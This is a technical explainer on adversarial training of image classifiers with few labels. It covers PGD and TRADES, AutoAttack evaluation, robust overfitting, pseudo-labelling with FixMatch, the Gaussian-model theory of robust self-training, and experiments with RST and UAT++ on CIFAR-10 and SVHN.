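# Adversarial training with very few labels: robust self-training and the refinement of pseudo-labels

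## Background: adversarial training and learning from few labels

Adversarial training teaches image classifiers to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gets them wrong. It usually requires a human label for every training image. Labelling is expensive and slow, while unlabelled images are often plentiful, so researchers have studied how well adversarial training can work with a small labelled set, sometimes only a few images per class. This work combines adversarial robustness with semi-supervised learning, which uses labelled and unlabelled data together, and it borrows terms from both fields.

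### The threat model and the attack

A claim that a classifier is robust means little unless it specifies what the attacker may do. The usual rule in this literature lets the attacker change every colour value in an image $x$ by at most a fixed amount ε, producing any $x'$ with $\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, where the ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest single change. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget ε is 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so each may change by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under attack, and is meaningful only when reported with the attack and budget used.

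Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote training against such an attacker as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, $y$ for the true label and $L$ for the loss, normally cross-entropy. The inner maximisation is the attack: find the permitted change δ that hurts most. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, carried out on the attacked image. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training relies on an approximation, projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the update

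$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The gradient gives the direction in which each colour value should move to raise the loss. PGD keeps only the gradient's sign, moves each value by the step size α in that direction, and then applies the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$, which clips any value more than ε from the original back to that limit.

In a toy example, an "image" of two values, $x = (0.50, 0.40)$, has true class +1, and a linear classifier with score $f(x) = 3x_1 - 2x_2 - 0.6$ predicts +1 whenever the score is positive. The score is 0.1, so the prediction is barely correct. With the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-yf(x)})$, the gradient with respect to the image is $-0.475 \times (3,-2)$, or about (−1.43, 0.95), and its signs are (−1, +1). One step of size 2/255 therefore moves the image to (0.492, 0.408), which lowers the score to 0.061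 and raises the loss from 0.644 to 0.663. Two more steps bring the score to −0.018, making the prediction wrong. A fourth step reaches the edge of the budget, and the projection would undo a fifth. The whole budget can lower the score by at most 5 × 8/255 = 0.157, where 5 is the sum of the absolute weights, so any point of class +1 that scores above 0.157 is safe. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values instead of two, and small changes to each of them add up, which partly explains how an invisible change can overturn a confident prediction.

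Mądry and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 against seven PGD steps per image, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. It reached 87.3% standard accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy under PGD-20, a 20-step attack. The same network reached 95.2% standard accuracy with ordinary training. Later methods have raised robust accuracy, but the loss of standard accuracy has been hard to eliminate.

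This scheme uses the label $y$ twice, in the gradient that guides the attack and in the loss that trains the network. It therefore cannot use unlabeled images, as Yang, Kong and Kim (2023) point out in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Low-Label Regime via Adaptively Weighted Regularization*.

### TRADES, and where labels enter

A different loss loosens this dependence. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into two parts. The natural error is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong with no attack at all. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, so that an attacker can push them across. Their loss, TRADES, has a term for each. Most later work on few labels writes it as

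$$\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}(f(x), y) \;+\; \lambda \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p(\cdot|x')\big)$$

The clean term, on the left, is the cross-entropy between the prediction on the unaltered image and the true label. The consistency term, on the right, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far two probability distributions differ) between the prediction on the unaltered image and the prediction on an attacked copy. PGD finds that copy by maximising the divergence. PGD has to start from a slightly displaced image because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at $x$.

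The weight λ controls the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Zhang and colleagues write the same weight as 1/λ, which causes some confusion when comparing papers. In their CIFAR-10 experiments with a ResNet-18, raising the weight from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 44.7% to 50.6% and reduced standard accuracy from 87.0% to 81.7%.

Zhang and colleagues note that the consistency term does not contain $y$, and suggest that extra unlabelled images could improve the estimate of it. Training on this term can push the decision boundary away from the images without labels, but labels are needed to place the boundary between the right images. In a toy example from the same paper, a classifier that gives every input the same answer is perfectly consistent, since no attack can change its prediction, yet it is wrong half the time on a balanced two-class problem. Only the clean term, which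 needs labels, rules out such a classifier.

When few images are labelled, a developer can either compute the clean term on those images alone or find substitute labels for the rest. Yang and colleagues report that unmodified TRADES performs poorly in the semi-supervised setting. Robust self-training uses the second approach. A non-robust teacher model labels the unlabelled images, and a student model then trains adversarially on all the images.

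### Why AutoAttack is stricter than PGD

PGD is used to test robustness as well as to train for it, but it can overestimate robustness because it may miss adversarial examples. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified its fixed step size as one of two causes of these failures. The loss tends to level off after a few iterations whatever the step size, so a high iteration count does not guarantee a strong attack.

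The other cause is the cross-entropy loss. When a network assigns its chosen class a probability very near 1, the gradient of the loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. This can happen even if the network isn't robust, because multiplying its logits (the raw class scores) by a large constant pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1 without changing any of its decisions. Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradients were zero in almost every coordinate, which made PGD ineffective. After they divided the logits by a constant, the same attack gave a much more accurate estimate of the defence's robustness.

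AutoAttack, their remedy, is an ensemble of four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all of them. Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD, which begins with a step of 2ε and halves it when progress stalls, restarting from the best point found so far. One version maximises cross-entropy. The other uses the difference of logits ratio,

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

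where $z$ are the logits and $\pi_1$ and $\pi_3$ mark the largest and third largest. (AutoAttack itself runs a variant of this loss that aims at particular wrong classes.) Rescaling the logits changes the numerator and the denominator alike and leaves the ratio alone, so the trick with the constant no longer works. The ensemble also contains FAB, another gradient-based attack, and Square Attack, which sends up to 5,000 altered images to the model and looks only at the outputs. Vanishing gradients do not hinder it.

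Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it returned a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%.

The gap between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack matters just as much with few labels. *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation* (Ye, Kannan and Prasanna, 2024) reports that a robust self-training model reached 55.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20, 54.8% under PGD-40 and 50.7% under AutoAttack. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, accuracy fell from 59.9% under PGD-20 to 49.1% under AutoAttack. Sometimes the choice of attack reverses the ranking of two methods. ARMOURED, a low-label method that selects pseudo-labels with an ensemble, had a reported accuracy of 55.1% on CIFAR-10 under seven-step PGD, against 52.4% for the method of Yang and colleagues.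 Under AutoAttack, ARMOURED scored 35.2% and the method of Yang and colleagues scored 47.4%. Yang and colleagues attribute ARMOURED's drop mainly to gradient masking, in which a model's gradients mislead the attack while adversarial examples remain easy to find by other means.

An AutoAttack score is best read as an upper bound on true robustness, though a much tighter one than PGD gives. For some models, another attack has reduced accuracy further than AutoAttack did. RobustBench, a leaderboard of more than 120 defences according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), therefore lists both the accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy under any known attack for each defence.

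### Robust overfitting

Adversarially trained networks get worse on test images as training continues, which seldom happens in ordinary training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, named this effect robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, their model's robust accuracy under ten-step PGD peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, although the loss on attacked training images kept falling. Robust accuracy fell from 61.0% to 54.4% on SVHN and from 28.1% to 21.4% on CIFAR-100. TRADES does not prevent the effect. In their reproduction of it, robust accuracy fell from 55.9% at its best to 49.4%.

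Training such a model therefore involves choosing a checkpoint, a copy saved during training, and this choice can matter more than the choice of method. Rice and colleagues found that plain PGD training, stopped at the right moment, matched the published TRADES result, so a good part of the apparent progress since 2017 had come from early stopping. They also tried regularisation and data augmentation, but none beat early stopping on its own. The one partial exception was extra data from semi-supervised learning, which improved robust accuracy at some epochs, though accuracy varied widely between epochs. Proper early stopping needs held-out labelled images, which are scarce in the few-label setting.

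### Pseudo-labels and FixMatch

A pseudo-label is a label that a model, rather than a person, assigns to an image. If a model gives an image a probability of 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog, the hard pseudo-label is "cat" and the soft pseudo-label is the pair of probabilities. Only the soft label keeps the model's uncertainty in the training data.

*A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2024) describes two ideas behind training a model on its own guesses. The older is entropy minimisation. Training a model on its own hard labels pushes its predictions towards certainty, which lowers their entropy. For example, a two-class prediction of 0.6 and 0.4 has an entropy of 0.67 nats, while one of 0.95 and 0.05 has an entropy of 0.20 nats. Greater certainty helps if images of the same class form dense clusters with sparse regions between them, because a classifier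 that is certain about nearly every image must have its decision boundary in those sparse regions. It does harm where the first guess was wrong, because training makes the model more certain of its mistake.

Consistency regularisation, the newer idea, trains the model to give nearly the same output for an image and a perturbed copy of it. The TRADES consistency term is an example that uses the worst perturbation within the budget instead of a random one.

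FixMatch, the semi-supervised algorithm that most often supplies the teacher in the work on few labels, combines the two ideas. It makes two copies of each unlabelled image $x_j$, a weakly altered one $x_j^w$ (by a flip or a small shift, say) and a strongly distorted one $x_j^s$. In the notation of Yang and colleagues, slightly simplified, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{n_l}\sum_{i}\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}(f(x_i), y_i) + \frac{1}{n_\tau}\sum_{j}\mathbf{1}\{\max_c p(c|x_j^w) > \tau\}\;\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}(f(x_j^s), \hat y_j)$$

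The sum on the left is the ordinary supervised loss on the $n_l$ labelled images. In the sum on the right, $\hat y_j$ is the class to which the model assigns the highest probability for the weakly altered copy, and the model is trained to predict that class from the distorted copy. The indicator admits an image only if the model's confidence exceeds a threshold τ, typically 0.95, and $n_\tau$ counts the images that pass. For example, an image classified as a cat with probability 0.97 enters the loss with the hard label "cat". At 0.80 it contributes nothing, but it may enter later if the model's confidence rises. Few images pass early in training, when the model makes most of its worst predictions, so the threshold helps keep those predictions out of the loss.

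This works very well when the only goal is standard accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues trained a FixMatch model with 4,000 labels to 95.9% accuracy, compared with 96.0% for ordinary supervised training with all 50,000.

FixMatch's accuracy does not carry over to attacked images. Ye and colleagues measured a FixMatch model on CIFAR-10 at 95.08% standard accuracy and 0.00% under AutoAttack. Their SVHN model fell from 97.40% to 0.00%. FixMatch trains the model to ignore distortions, some of them severe, but those distortions are not chosen to defeat the model. In the earlier linear classifier, with 3,072 weights of equal size, moving each colour value up or down by ε at random typically shifts the score about 55 times less (the square root of 3,072) than PGD does with the same budget. Stability under random change is therefore weak evidence of stability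 under attack, and a FixMatch model can serve as a teacher but not as the finished classifier.

### The datasets, and what a label share amounts to

The experiments use five image datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images, in 10 and 100 classes. SVHN has about 73,000 training images of the ten digits. STL-10 also has ten classes, and most of its training images are unlabelled because its makers designed it for research on learning from few labels. TinyImageNet-200, a reduced version of ImageNet, has 200 classes.

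The label budget is how many true labels a method may use. Papers give it as a count or as a share of the training set, and the same budget can look very different in the two forms. In their main comparisons, Ye and colleagues and Yang and colleagues keep 4,000 labels on each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 1,000 on SVHN. Yang and colleagues add a harder test with 500 labels on CIFAR-10, 2,000 on CIFAR-100 and 100 on SVHN. In some experiments, the share is of the 45,000 CIFAR-10 images that remain after 5,000 are set aside for validation.

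| Dataset | Labels used | Share of training images | Average per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 of 50,000 | 8% | 400 |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 of 50,000 | 1% | 50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90 of 45,000 | 0.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4,000 of 50,000 | 8% | 40 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,000 of 50,000 | 4% | 20 |
| SVHN | 1,000 of about 73,000 | 1.4% | 100 |
| SVHN | 100 of about 73,000 | 0.14% | 10 |

The same 8% amounts to 400 labeled examples per class on CIFAR-10 but only 40 on CIFAR-100. SVHN's 1.4% provides more labels per class than CIFAR-100's 8%. On TinyImageNet-200, labeling nine images per class would take 1,800 labels.

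## The view that unlabelled data can replace labels

Adversarially trained networks do far worse on attacked test images than on attacked training images, which suggests that they have seen too few examples. Building on this observation, some researchers argued in 2018 and 2019 that robustness takes much more training data than ordinary accuracy does, but that the extra data need no labels. On this view, a developer would label only enough images to train an accurate non-robust classifier, and the rest could be unlabelled.

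Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) made the claim about data in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Their wide residual network, adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly, though its standard accuracy was about 87%. Well-tuned convolutional networks rarely overfit that badly in ordinary training. When the researchers trained on increasingly large subsets of SVHN, standard accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

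Four groups independently claimed in 2019 that unlabelled data can replace labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the expected robust error much as TRADES does, into an accuracy part that depends on labels and a stability part that does not. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, observed that the stability part is larger. For example, the network of Mądry and colleagues misclassifies 12.7% of test images without an attack and another 41.5% only under attack, and unlabelled images might reduce the second figure.

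### The Gaussian model

Schmidt and colleagues made the claim about data precise in a model simple enough to solve. Each data point $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, and its class $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The point is its class mean, $\mu$ or $-\mu$, plus independent normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate, so $x$ follows the distribution $\mathcal N(y\mu, \sigma^2 I)$.

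A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of $\theta^\top x$. As in the two-value example earlier, the worst attack lowers the score of the true class by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With $Q(t)$ for the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$, the two error rates are

$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{standard}} = Q\!\left(\frac{\mu^\top\theta}{\sigma\|\theta\|_2}\right), \qquad \mathrm{err}_{\text{robust}} = Q\!\left(\frac{\mu^\top\theta - \epsilon\|\theta\|_1}{\sigma\|\theta\|_2}\right)$$

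The learner knows σ but not μ, and estimates μ by averaging the labelled points after flipping the sign of those in class −1:

$$\hat\theta_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i$$

Each weight then equals the true coordinate of μ plus leftover noise of standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt n$.

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, scale the model by setting $\|\mu\|^2 = d$ and $\sigma = (n_0 d)^{1/4}$. The number $n_0$ is then roughly how many labelled points the averaging rule needs for useful standard accuracy. A short calculation shows why robustness needs more. The squared length of $\hat\theta_n$ is about $d(1+\sigma^2/n)$, so a typical point lies

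$$\frac{\sqrt d}{\sigma\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/n}}$$

standard deviations on the correct side of the boundary. At $n = n_0$ this is about 1. The attack can take away up to $\epsilon\sqrt d/\sigma$, so the classifier is safe once $1/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/n}$ exceeds ε. That happens when $n$ is around $\epsilon^2\sigma^2$, or

$$n_0\cdot\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$$

Take $n_0 = 10$, $d$ = 10 million, ε = 0.2 and a μ whose coordinates are all 1. The noise σ is then 100, so the attacker may change each coordinate by only 1/500 of its natural noise. The formula gives 10 × 0.04 × 1,000 = 400 labelled points for robustness, against 10 for standard accuracy. Putting these values into the two error formulas gives approximately:

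| Labelled points | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 0.08% | 97% |
| 400 | below 0.0001% | 12% |
| 1,600 | below 0.0001% | below 0.0001% |

The classifier trained on 100 points is nearly perfect on ordinary points but nearly useless under attack, because its weights still contain ten times as much noise as signal. On ordinary points, the noise mostly cancels across the ten million weights, but an attacker can exploit every weight, including those that are pure noise. More data helps by averaging out the noise.

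The figure of 400 ignores constants. Carmon and colleagues' theorem for the averaging rule has a constant of 4, which would make it 1,600. The scaling, unlike the exact figure, carries over to other cases. Doubling ε quadruples the requirement, and multiplying $d$ by 100 raises it tenfold, while the number of points needed for standard accuracy stays at $n_0$.

Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no other learning rule could close the gap. When a single labelled point already gives a standard error of at most 1%, any algorithm that sees fewer than about $\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ labelled points has a robust error close to one half, no better than always giving the same answer. Like most such bounds, this one is informative only when $d$ is very large. In the example above, the version that Carmon and colleagues state, which divides the 400 by $8\log d$, would rule out only learners with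 three or fewer labelled points.

The gap also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second model in which every coordinate is either +1 or −1, similar to the handwritten digits in MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. Linear classifiers again need many more points for robustness. But rounding each coordinate to +1 or −1 first removes any small perturbation, so a classifier that does this becomes robust with no more data than standard accuracy requires. No such simple rounding is available for photographs.

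### Replacing labelled points with unlabelled ones

Carmon and colleagues apply self-training to the Gaussian model. A teacher, $\hat\theta_{n}$, averages $n_0$ or more labelled points. It assigns each unlabelled point $\tilde x_i$ the pseudo-label $\tilde y_i = \mathrm{sign}(\tilde x_i^\top\hat\theta_{n})$, and the student is the average of $\tilde y_i\tilde x_i$ over the $\tilde n$ unlabelled points. They prove that the student's expected robust error is at most 0.1% once

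$$\tilde n \ge 288\cdot n_0\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$$

provided that $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ is large enough. Apart from the constant, this is the number of labelled points that robustness would otherwise have needed. The entire extra demand falls on unlabelled data.

The proof starts by splitting the student into signal and noise. Writing $\xi_i$ for the noise in point $i$ and $y_i$ for its hidden true class,

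$$\hat\theta_{\text{student}} = \gamma\mu + \frac{1}{\tilde n}\sum_{i=1}^{\tilde n}\tilde y_i\xi_i, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{\tilde n}\sum_{i=1}^{\tilde n}\tilde y_i y_i$$

γ is the average over the pseudo-labels of +1 for each correct label and −1 for each wrong one, so it equals 1 minus twice the share of wrong labels. A teacher trained on $n_0$ points mislabels at most about a third of the unlabelled points, which keeps γ above 1/6 with high probability. The noise term shrinks as $\tilde n$ grows, so the student's direction gets closer to that of μ. Only the direction of θ affects a linear classifier's predictions.

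One remaining difficulty is that the pseudo-labels depend on the noise, since the teacher errs on exactly those points whose noise pushed them across its boundary. But each pseudo-label depends on its point only along one direction, that of the teacher's weights. In the other $d-1$ directions the noise is independent of the pseudo-label and averages out as usual, and the contamination in a single direction out of millions is too small to matter.

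In the running example, the teacher trained on 10 labels mislabels 16% of the points, so γ is 0.68. By the calculation in the next part, about 860 unlabelled points can then replace 400 labelled ones. The constant in the theorem would require 115,200, so the proven bound is very loose.

Uesato and colleagues prove a similar result for their method, unsupervised adversarial training (UAT). In their model, one labelled point and on the order of $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ unlabelled points reduce the robust error to 1%. One label is enough because they adopt the setting in which a single labelled point already yields an accurate classifier, with noise of at most $d^{1/4}/32$, so their teacher is very accurate from the start.

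Both theorems therefore assume that there are enough labels for good standard accuracy, which may not be true with only a few labels per class on CIFAR-10.

Carmon and colleagues acknowledge another difference between the Gaussian model and real images. In the Gaussian model, any sufficiently accurate classifier is automatically robust, so the student needs only averaging, without adversarial training. When they ran ordinary self-training on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra images, the network reached 96.4% standard accuracy but 0% robust accuracy. The theory explains how unlabelled data could supply the examples that robust learning lacks, but a neural network still needs an adversarial loss to use them. Carmon and colleagues leave open whether enough unlabelled data would close every gap of this kind.

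### What wrong pseudo-labels cost

The same split into signal and noise gives the price of bad pseudo-labels. Suppose that each pseudo-label is wrong with probability η, independently of everything else about the point. The average of $\tilde y_i y_i$ is then $(1-\eta)-\eta = 1-2\eta$, and the signal in the student shrinks from μ to $(1-2\eta)\mu$. The noise does not shrink, because flipping the sign of symmetric noise leaves its distribution unchanged. The student's weights are approximately

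$$(1-2\eta)\mu + \mathcal N\!\left(0, \tfrac{\sigma^2}{\tilde n}I\right)$$

Dividing all the weights by $1-2\eta$ changes no prediction, and turns this into μ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2/\big(\tilde n(1-2\eta)^2\big)$. That is what $\tilde n(1-2\eta)^2$ correctly labelled points would have given. To make up for the errors, the developer needs

$$\frac{1}{(1-2\eta)^2}$$

times as many unlabelled points. The factor is about 1.6 at η = 0.1, 4 at η = 0.25 and 25 at η = 0.4. In the running example the 400 points become 625 at η = 0.1 and 10,000 at η = 0.4. At η = 0.5 the labels are coin tosses and no amount of data helps.

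Irrelevant data also increases the amount of data needed. Carmon and colleagues analyse a mixture in which only a share $r$ of the unlabelled points belongs to either class and the rest are noise. This multiplies the signal by $r$, so the total number of points needed grows by a factor of $1/r^2$. If half the points are irrelevant, the developer needs four times as many in all.

Collecting more unlabelled images, which is inexpensive, can make up for moderately wrong pseudo-labels if the errors are independent of $x$, but a real teacher's errors are not. Suppose a teacher is wrong on 10% of images. If the errors fall at random, about 90% of each kind of image still has the right label, and averaging recovers the truth with about 1.6 times as many images as correct labels would need. If the teacher instead labels every grey cat as a dog, collecting more grey cats only gives the student more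 wrongly labelled examples. The factor $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ no longer applies, because the error does not average out.

The proof by Carmon and colleagues avoids this problem only because their teacher's errors depend on one direction among very many. Nothing guarantees this for a neural network. Uesato and colleagues note that, given enough unlabelled data, a student trained on fixed pseudo-labels recovers a smoothed version of its teacher that agrees with the teacher on unaltered images. Such a student repeats the teacher's systematic errors.

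### Other theory on labels and data

*Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations in Learning from Incomplete Data* (Najafi, Maeda and colleagues, 2019) gives a condition on the share of data that needs labels. Its attacker may shift the whole data distribution by a limited amount, instead of changing each image separately. For each unlabelled image, the method computes the adversarial loss under every possible label and combines these losses with a soft minimum. One parameter sets how much weight the label with the lowest loss receives. At one extreme, the method uses only that label, as ordinary self-training does. In the middle it averages the losses over all labels, and at the other extreme it uses only the label with the highest loss.

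Their analysis introduces a minimal supervision ratio, the labelled share of the dataset above which they can bound the true adversarial risk. The ratio depends on the family of classifiers and the distribution of the data, so it can differ between datasets. A developer can lower it to suit any number of labels by changing the method's parameters, but this loosens the bound. In experiments, their method outperformed ordinary pseudo-labelling on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. It also outperformed virtual adversarial training (VAT), an older method that penalises unstable predictions on unlabelled images, on SVHN, and did about as well as VAT on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

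Later theoretical work questioned whether more data, labelled or not, always helps. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) finds that enlarging the training set can raise a robust model's accuracy on unaltered images, lower it, or do each in turn. It also cites a proof by Chen and colleagues that extra data can widen the gap in accuracy between a robust model and a standard one. Both results weaken the general rule that people drew from the Gaussian theorems, but neither contradicts the theorems themselves, which concern robust error in one particular model.

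### The algorithms: RST and UAT++

Carmon and colleagues call their method for neural networks robust self-training (RST). It has the same two stages as in the Gaussian model, but with a different loss in each:

1. Train a teacher on the labelled images with ordinary cross-entropy.
2. Let the teacher assign a hard pseudo-label to every unlabelled image.
3. Train a student from scratch with a robust loss on all the images, giving the pseudo-labelled ones a weight $w$.

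The teacher trains without attacks because its only job is to label unaltered images, and a non-robust network does that more accurately.

Uesato and colleagues propose three variants of UAT. UAT-OT uses online targets, which are the student's own current predictions. It applies only a consistency term like that of TRADES to the unlabelled images, and needs no pseudo-labels. UAT-FT uses fixed targets, which are pseudo-labels from a teacher, and runs ordinary adversarial training on them. UAT++ adds the two losses and gave the best results of the three. It follows the same procedure as RST with a different robust loss. For an image $x$ with true label or pseudo-label $\hat y$, the methods compare as follows.

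| | RST | UAT++ |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Ordinary training on the labelled images | Ordinary training on the labelled images |
| Pseudo-labels | Hard, fixed before the student trains | Hard, fixed before the student trains |
| Label term | $\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}(f(x),\hat y)$ | $\max_{x'}\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}(f(x'),\hat y)$ |
| Consistency term | $\lambda\max_{x'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(\cdot\vert x)\,\Vert\,p(\cdot\vert x'))$ | $\lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(\cdot\vert x)\,\Vert\,p(\cdot\vert x'))$, on the attacked image from the label term |
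| Weight λ | 6 | 5 |
| Attack in training | 10 PGD steps | 10 PGD steps |

RST uses the TRADES loss, with pseudo-labels for the unlabelled images. A wrong pseudo-label pulls the prediction on the unaltered image towards the wrong class, but it does not affect the attack, which maximises only the divergence. In UAT++ the pseudo-label also guides the attack. If it is wrong, PGD looks for a perturbation that moves the prediction away from the wrong class, and may move it towards the correct class. Carmon and colleagues could not determine which loss is better, because the two papers also differ in network size, batch size and choice of unlabelled images, and reached similar accuracy.

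Uesato and colleagues found that the consistency term worked on unlabelled images only if they held the target prediction constant while computing gradients or also used fixed pseudo-labels. Otherwise, the model learned to assign equal probability to every class on those images, and its test accuracy stayed close to chance. Such predictions are perfectly stable, like those of the constant classifier in the discussion of TRADES.

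### Experiments with mined images

For their main experiment, Carmon and colleagues took 500,000 extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small images gathered from search engines. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of this collection, but most of the collection shows none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the ten classes and an eleventh, "none of these". After removing near-copies of CIFAR-10 test images, they took the 50,000 images that the classifier rated most likely to belong to each class. Many of the images selected as frogs or deer showed something else.

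The student reached 89.7% standard accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 62.5% under a PGD attack that the researchers tuned against it, with 40 steps and five restarts, and 62.3% with 20 restarts. The published TRADES model, trained without extra images, reached 84.9% standard accuracy and 55.4% robust accuracy under the five-restart attack. RST thus improved both measures, whereas tuning the TRADES weight improves one but lowers the other. The extra images also removed the robust overfitting that the researchers saw when they trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

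This result shows that unlabelled images add robustness on top of full supervision. The teacher, which had 96.0% accuracy, and the student were both trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, and the classifier that selected the unlabelled images used those labels too. The experiment therefore does not show that unlabelled data can replace labels, although it is often read as evidence that robust training can do without them.

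Uesato and colleagues ran a similar experiment, also with all the CIFAR-10 labels, but tested it with a stronger attack called MultiTargeted, which targets each wrong class in turn with 200 steps and 20 restarts per class. With a network of the same depth as the published TRADES model and 200,000 mined images, UAT++ led TRADES by 5.1 points under a 20-step attack, but by only 0.8 points (53.4% against 52.6%) under MultiTargeted. A network three times as deep raised UAT++'s score to 56.3%. They argue that the larger training set needs a larger network, since the smaller one could not fit even the training images. Without a TRADES model of the same depth, the comparison does not separate the effect of the data from that of the network.

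More mined images did not always help. When Uesato and colleagues increased the number from 200,000 to 500,000, accuracy under the MultiTargeted attack fell from 53.4% to 49.0%, which they attribute to the larger share of irrelevant images. Carmon and colleagues tested relevance directly by mixing their 500,000 images with random ones. Robustness rose with the share of relevant images and was already near its highest value at 80%, while entirely random images gave almost no gain. They also found that 100,000 images gave about half the gain of 500,000, though they warn that they did not tune the training for each amount. The collection had few relevant images left to add, and later work overcame this limit with synthetic training images.

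Carmon and colleagues' SVHN experiment isolates the value of the labels better. SVHN has a core training set and 531,000 extra labelled images, which are easier. They trained one model on the core set alone, a second on both sets with the extra labels replaced by pseudo-labels, and a third on both sets with the true labels. Against PGD perturbations of up to 4/255, half the usual limit, robust accuracy was 75.3%, 86.0% and 86.4% respectively. The extra images therefore raised robust accuracy by 10.7 points with pseudo-labels and 11.1 points with true labels.

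That is strong evidence that most of the benefit comes from the images, but the conditions were easy. The teacher had 73,000 labels, and only 1.6% of its pseudo-labels on the extra set were wrong. At that error rate the Gaussian factor is 1.07, so even a method that is quite sensitive to wrong labels would have lost little.

### Experiments with few labels

The UAT paper is the most direct early test with few labels. Uesato and colleagues kept 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10 and used another 32,000 training images without their labels. On SVHN they kept 1,000 labels and used 60,000 unlabelled images, with a smaller attack budget of 0.01, about 2.6/255. They compared UAT++ with the best supervised method trained on only the labelled images, and with an "oracle" that had the true labels for all the images. The figures below are robust accuracies under a 20-step attack.

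| Dataset | Labelled images only | UAT++ | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| SVHN | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% |

Uesato and colleagues report that UAT++ captures 97.6% of the oracle's improvement on CIFAR-10 and 97.9% on SVHN. Those percentages match UAT++'s accuracy divided by the oracle's (54.1/55.5 on CIFAR-10), not the ratio of their gains. UAT++ gained 21.6 of the oracle's 23.0 points over the supervised baseline on CIFAR-10 and 18.4 of 20.2 on SVHN, or about 94% and 91%. The corrected figures still support the conclusion, but the remaining gap is two to four times as large as the published percentages imply.

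Two features of the design also make the result look better than it is. Uesato and colleagues used another 10,000 labelled images as a validation set to tune the learning-rate schedule, so the experiment used more than 4,000 labels. They also did not report the few-label models' accuracy against the MultiTargeted attack, although it lowered the accuracy of their strongest model from 63.7% to 56.3%.

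On CIFAR-10, UAT++ fell further behind the oracle as the number of labels shrank, even though the pool of images stayed about the same size. It reached 51.9% with 2,000 labels and 47.7% with 1,000, by which point the gap had grown from 1.4 to 7.8 points. In later comparisons with far fewer labels, its accuracy collapsed.

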